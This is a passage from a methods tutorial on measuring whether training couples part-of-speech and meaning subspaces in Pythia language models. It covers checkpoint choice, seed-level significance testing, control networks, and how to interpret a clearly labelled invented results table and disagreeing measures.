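Twelve checkpoints are enough for a first look: steps 0, 128, 512 and 1,000, then doublings from 2,000 to 128,000, and finally 143,000. Aubry and colleagues spaced theirs similarly. Van der Wal and colleagues cite evidence that several known circuits form in Pythia models between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, so a researcher with more computing time should add checkpoints there. Running the twelve checkpoints for ten seeds requires processing about 480 million tokens, or 0.16% of the tokens in one training run.

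The directions that carry part of speech at step 4,000 may carry something else at step 64,000. Van der Wal and colleagues trained classifiers for seven kinds of linguistic label and measured the angle between the subspaces the classifiers used at consecutive checkpoints. The angle increased until about step 1,000, stayed level until about step 10,000, then fell to around 20 degrees by the end. It roughly followed the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Directions may therefore be stable late in training because the steps are smaller, rather than because the representation is finished.

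Repeated rotations of 20 degrees add up. If a direction turned by 20 degrees ten times, each time in an unrelated way, it would end up about 58 degrees from where it started, and its projection onto the original direction would keep only 29% of its squared length.

Some of the measured angle may be noise, because two classifiers trained on different texts at the same checkpoint would also differ. The angle between them provides a baseline. At the other extreme, unrelated 20-dimensional subspaces of a 1,024-dimensional space have a smallest angle of about 74 degrees.

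Retraining the classifiers at each checkpoint solves most of the problem, because the new classifiers can find the information even if it has moved. Canonical correlation is also unaffected by rotations within A or within B. The researcher can then repeat the measurement, applying the final checkpoint's subspaces to every earlier checkpoint. If at step 8,000 the retrained subspaces are coupled but the final checkpoint's subspaces are not, the coupling already existed but used different directions. Using only the final subspaces would date the coupling too late.

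The test also depends on the classifiers' accuracy, which began to improve only around step 1,000 in van der Wal and colleagues' experiments. When a classifier barely works, its subspace is almost arbitrary, so we can learn little about part of speech or meaning from a low coupling score.

The researcher can't use angles to match subspaces across seeds, because each run starts from different random weights and its residual stream has its own axes. The researcher can still compare two runs' activations on the same documents, for example by computing the canonical correlations between the activations in A from each run.

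### What ten seeds can show

More documents make the measurement of one network more precise, but the researcher needs more networks to find out whether training reliably produces coupling. If training had no consistent effect, coupling would be as likely to fall as to rise in each seed. The probability of a rise would then be 1 in 1,024 for all ten seeds, 1.1% for at least nine, and 5.5% for at least eight. A 5% test therefore requires a rise in at least nine of the ten seeds. With only four seeds, even a rise in all four has a probability of 6%, which is too high to pass.

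Van der Wal and colleagues found that two of the ten runs of the 410-million-parameter model, seeds 3 and 4, had sudden spikes in training loss and performed worse at the end. During the unstable period, the spread of the weights' singular values increased and then dropped sharply. The re-randomised control should therefore copy the singular values from the same seed and checkpoint. The researcher should also decide how to treat these two runs before measuring their coupling. If the researcher excludes them, the test requires an increase in seven of the remaining eight seeds.

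Results should be reported for each seed, because an average of 0.3 could come from ten similar runs or from five at 0.6 and five near zero. In the second case, training can produce the coupling but doesn't always. Each seed in the suite changes both the initial weights and the batches, so comparing runs couldn't show which of the two caused a difference. Runs with similar performance could still differ in coupling. Van der Wal and colleagues found similar accuracy across most seeds but only moderate agreement on individual answers, about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

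In this study, the researcher could conclude that training coupled A and B if the trained network's correlation exceeds the shuffled threshold, and if both its correlation and its influence score exceed those of the untrained and re-randomised networks in at least nine of ten seeds. The researcher can then use the random subspaces to determine whether the coupling is specific to A and B.

### Reading an invented result

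The numbers in this table are invented. Each is an average over ten seeds. Every condition except the untrained network is measured at the final checkpoint.

| Condition (invented data) | Top canonical correlation | Influence, full replacement | Influence, quarter replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Untrained network | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Re-randomised weights | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
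| Random subspaces, trained network | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

In the trained network, the correlation is far above the chance threshold of 0.065, and replacing A changes B by about a third as much as replacing the whole text would. The quarter replacement has a quarter of the effect, so the influence doesn't depend on an extreme change. A and B are coupled in both senses, but this row doesn't show why.

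The untrained network's correlation of 0.30 is also far above chance. Testing only against shuffled documents would have shown significant coupling before training. The regression removed only the linear effect of the current token, and both layers still respond to the same preceding words. Training raised the correlation from 0.30 to 0.58, and the influence score from 0.05 to 0.32.

The re-randomised network scores higher than the untrained one on both measures. Its singular vectors are random, so its learned singular values and embeddings must account for the difference. The trained network scores higher still, so the learned singular vectors also contribute. Its correlation is 0.28 higher than the untrained network's and 0.21 higher than the re-randomised network's, and the researcher should report both differences.

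Random subspaces of the trained network are coupled too, though less than A and B. Training seems to have increased coupling between the two layers generally, with a larger increase for A and B. If the random subspaces had scored 0.57 and 0.31, the researcher could still have concluded that training coupled the layers, but not that part of speech and meaning had a special role.

If at least nine seeds show the same differences, the claim passes. The correlation could still come mostly from the shared context rather than from A's influence on B. To check, the researcher can replace only A's component along its top canonical direction. If the influence explains the correlation, B should change mainly along the partner direction.

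### When the measures disagree

Other combinations of results would lead to different conclusions.

| Pattern | Likely explanations | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Coupling is equally high in the trained and untrained networks | The architecture or the shared input produces it | Look at the later canonical correlations, in case the first was already near 1 |
| Dependence rises, but ablation has no effect | Both parts learned to represent the same property of the text, or a backup replaces A | Ablate A together with possible backups |
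| Ablation has an effect, but there is no linear dependence | A gates or flips another signal | Estimate mutual information, with the other signal included |
| Weights align, but ablation has no effect | The channel carries no signal on these texts, or another path cancels it | Measure the variation along the aligned directions, and the direct effect |
| The effect vanishes with a milder ablation | A component has a threshold, or the full replacement creates an unnatural state | Try several doses and more similar documents |

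Suppose the correlation rises from 0.30 to 0.58, but the influence score stays at 0.05. Layers 5 and 20 may each have learned to detect questions by attending to earlier tokens. In that case, training has increased the statistical dependence between A and B without making A influence B, so only half of the claim holds. The researcher should first check whether another layer carries the same information and compensates when A is ablated, by ablating A and any such layer together.

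In the opposite case, the influence score is 0.30 but the correlation is only 0.05. A may gate or flip a signal that reaches B from elsewhere. As in the earlier gate examples, mutual information may also miss this unless the researcher includes that signal. A still influences B, and if the controls lack this influence, training has produced causal coupling that the correlation did not detect.

Aligned weights are weaker evidence than either measure. If layer 20 reads A only through neurons that these texts never activate, testing other kinds of text, such as code, could reveal the influence. If a layer in between cancels A's contribution, measuring the direct effect would reveal it.

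A milder ablation helps show whether an influence operates in normal use. If the full replacement gives 0.32 and the quarter replacement gives 0.00 instead of about 0.08, a quarter of the effect, B responds only to large changes. The network may have a real threshold, or the full replacement may have created a combination that never occurs in real text. The researcher can check by repeating the full replacement with pairs of documents that have the same preceding words but use the current word differently, such as "run" as a noun and as a verb. An effect that persists in these pairs is more likely to be part of the model's normal behaviour.
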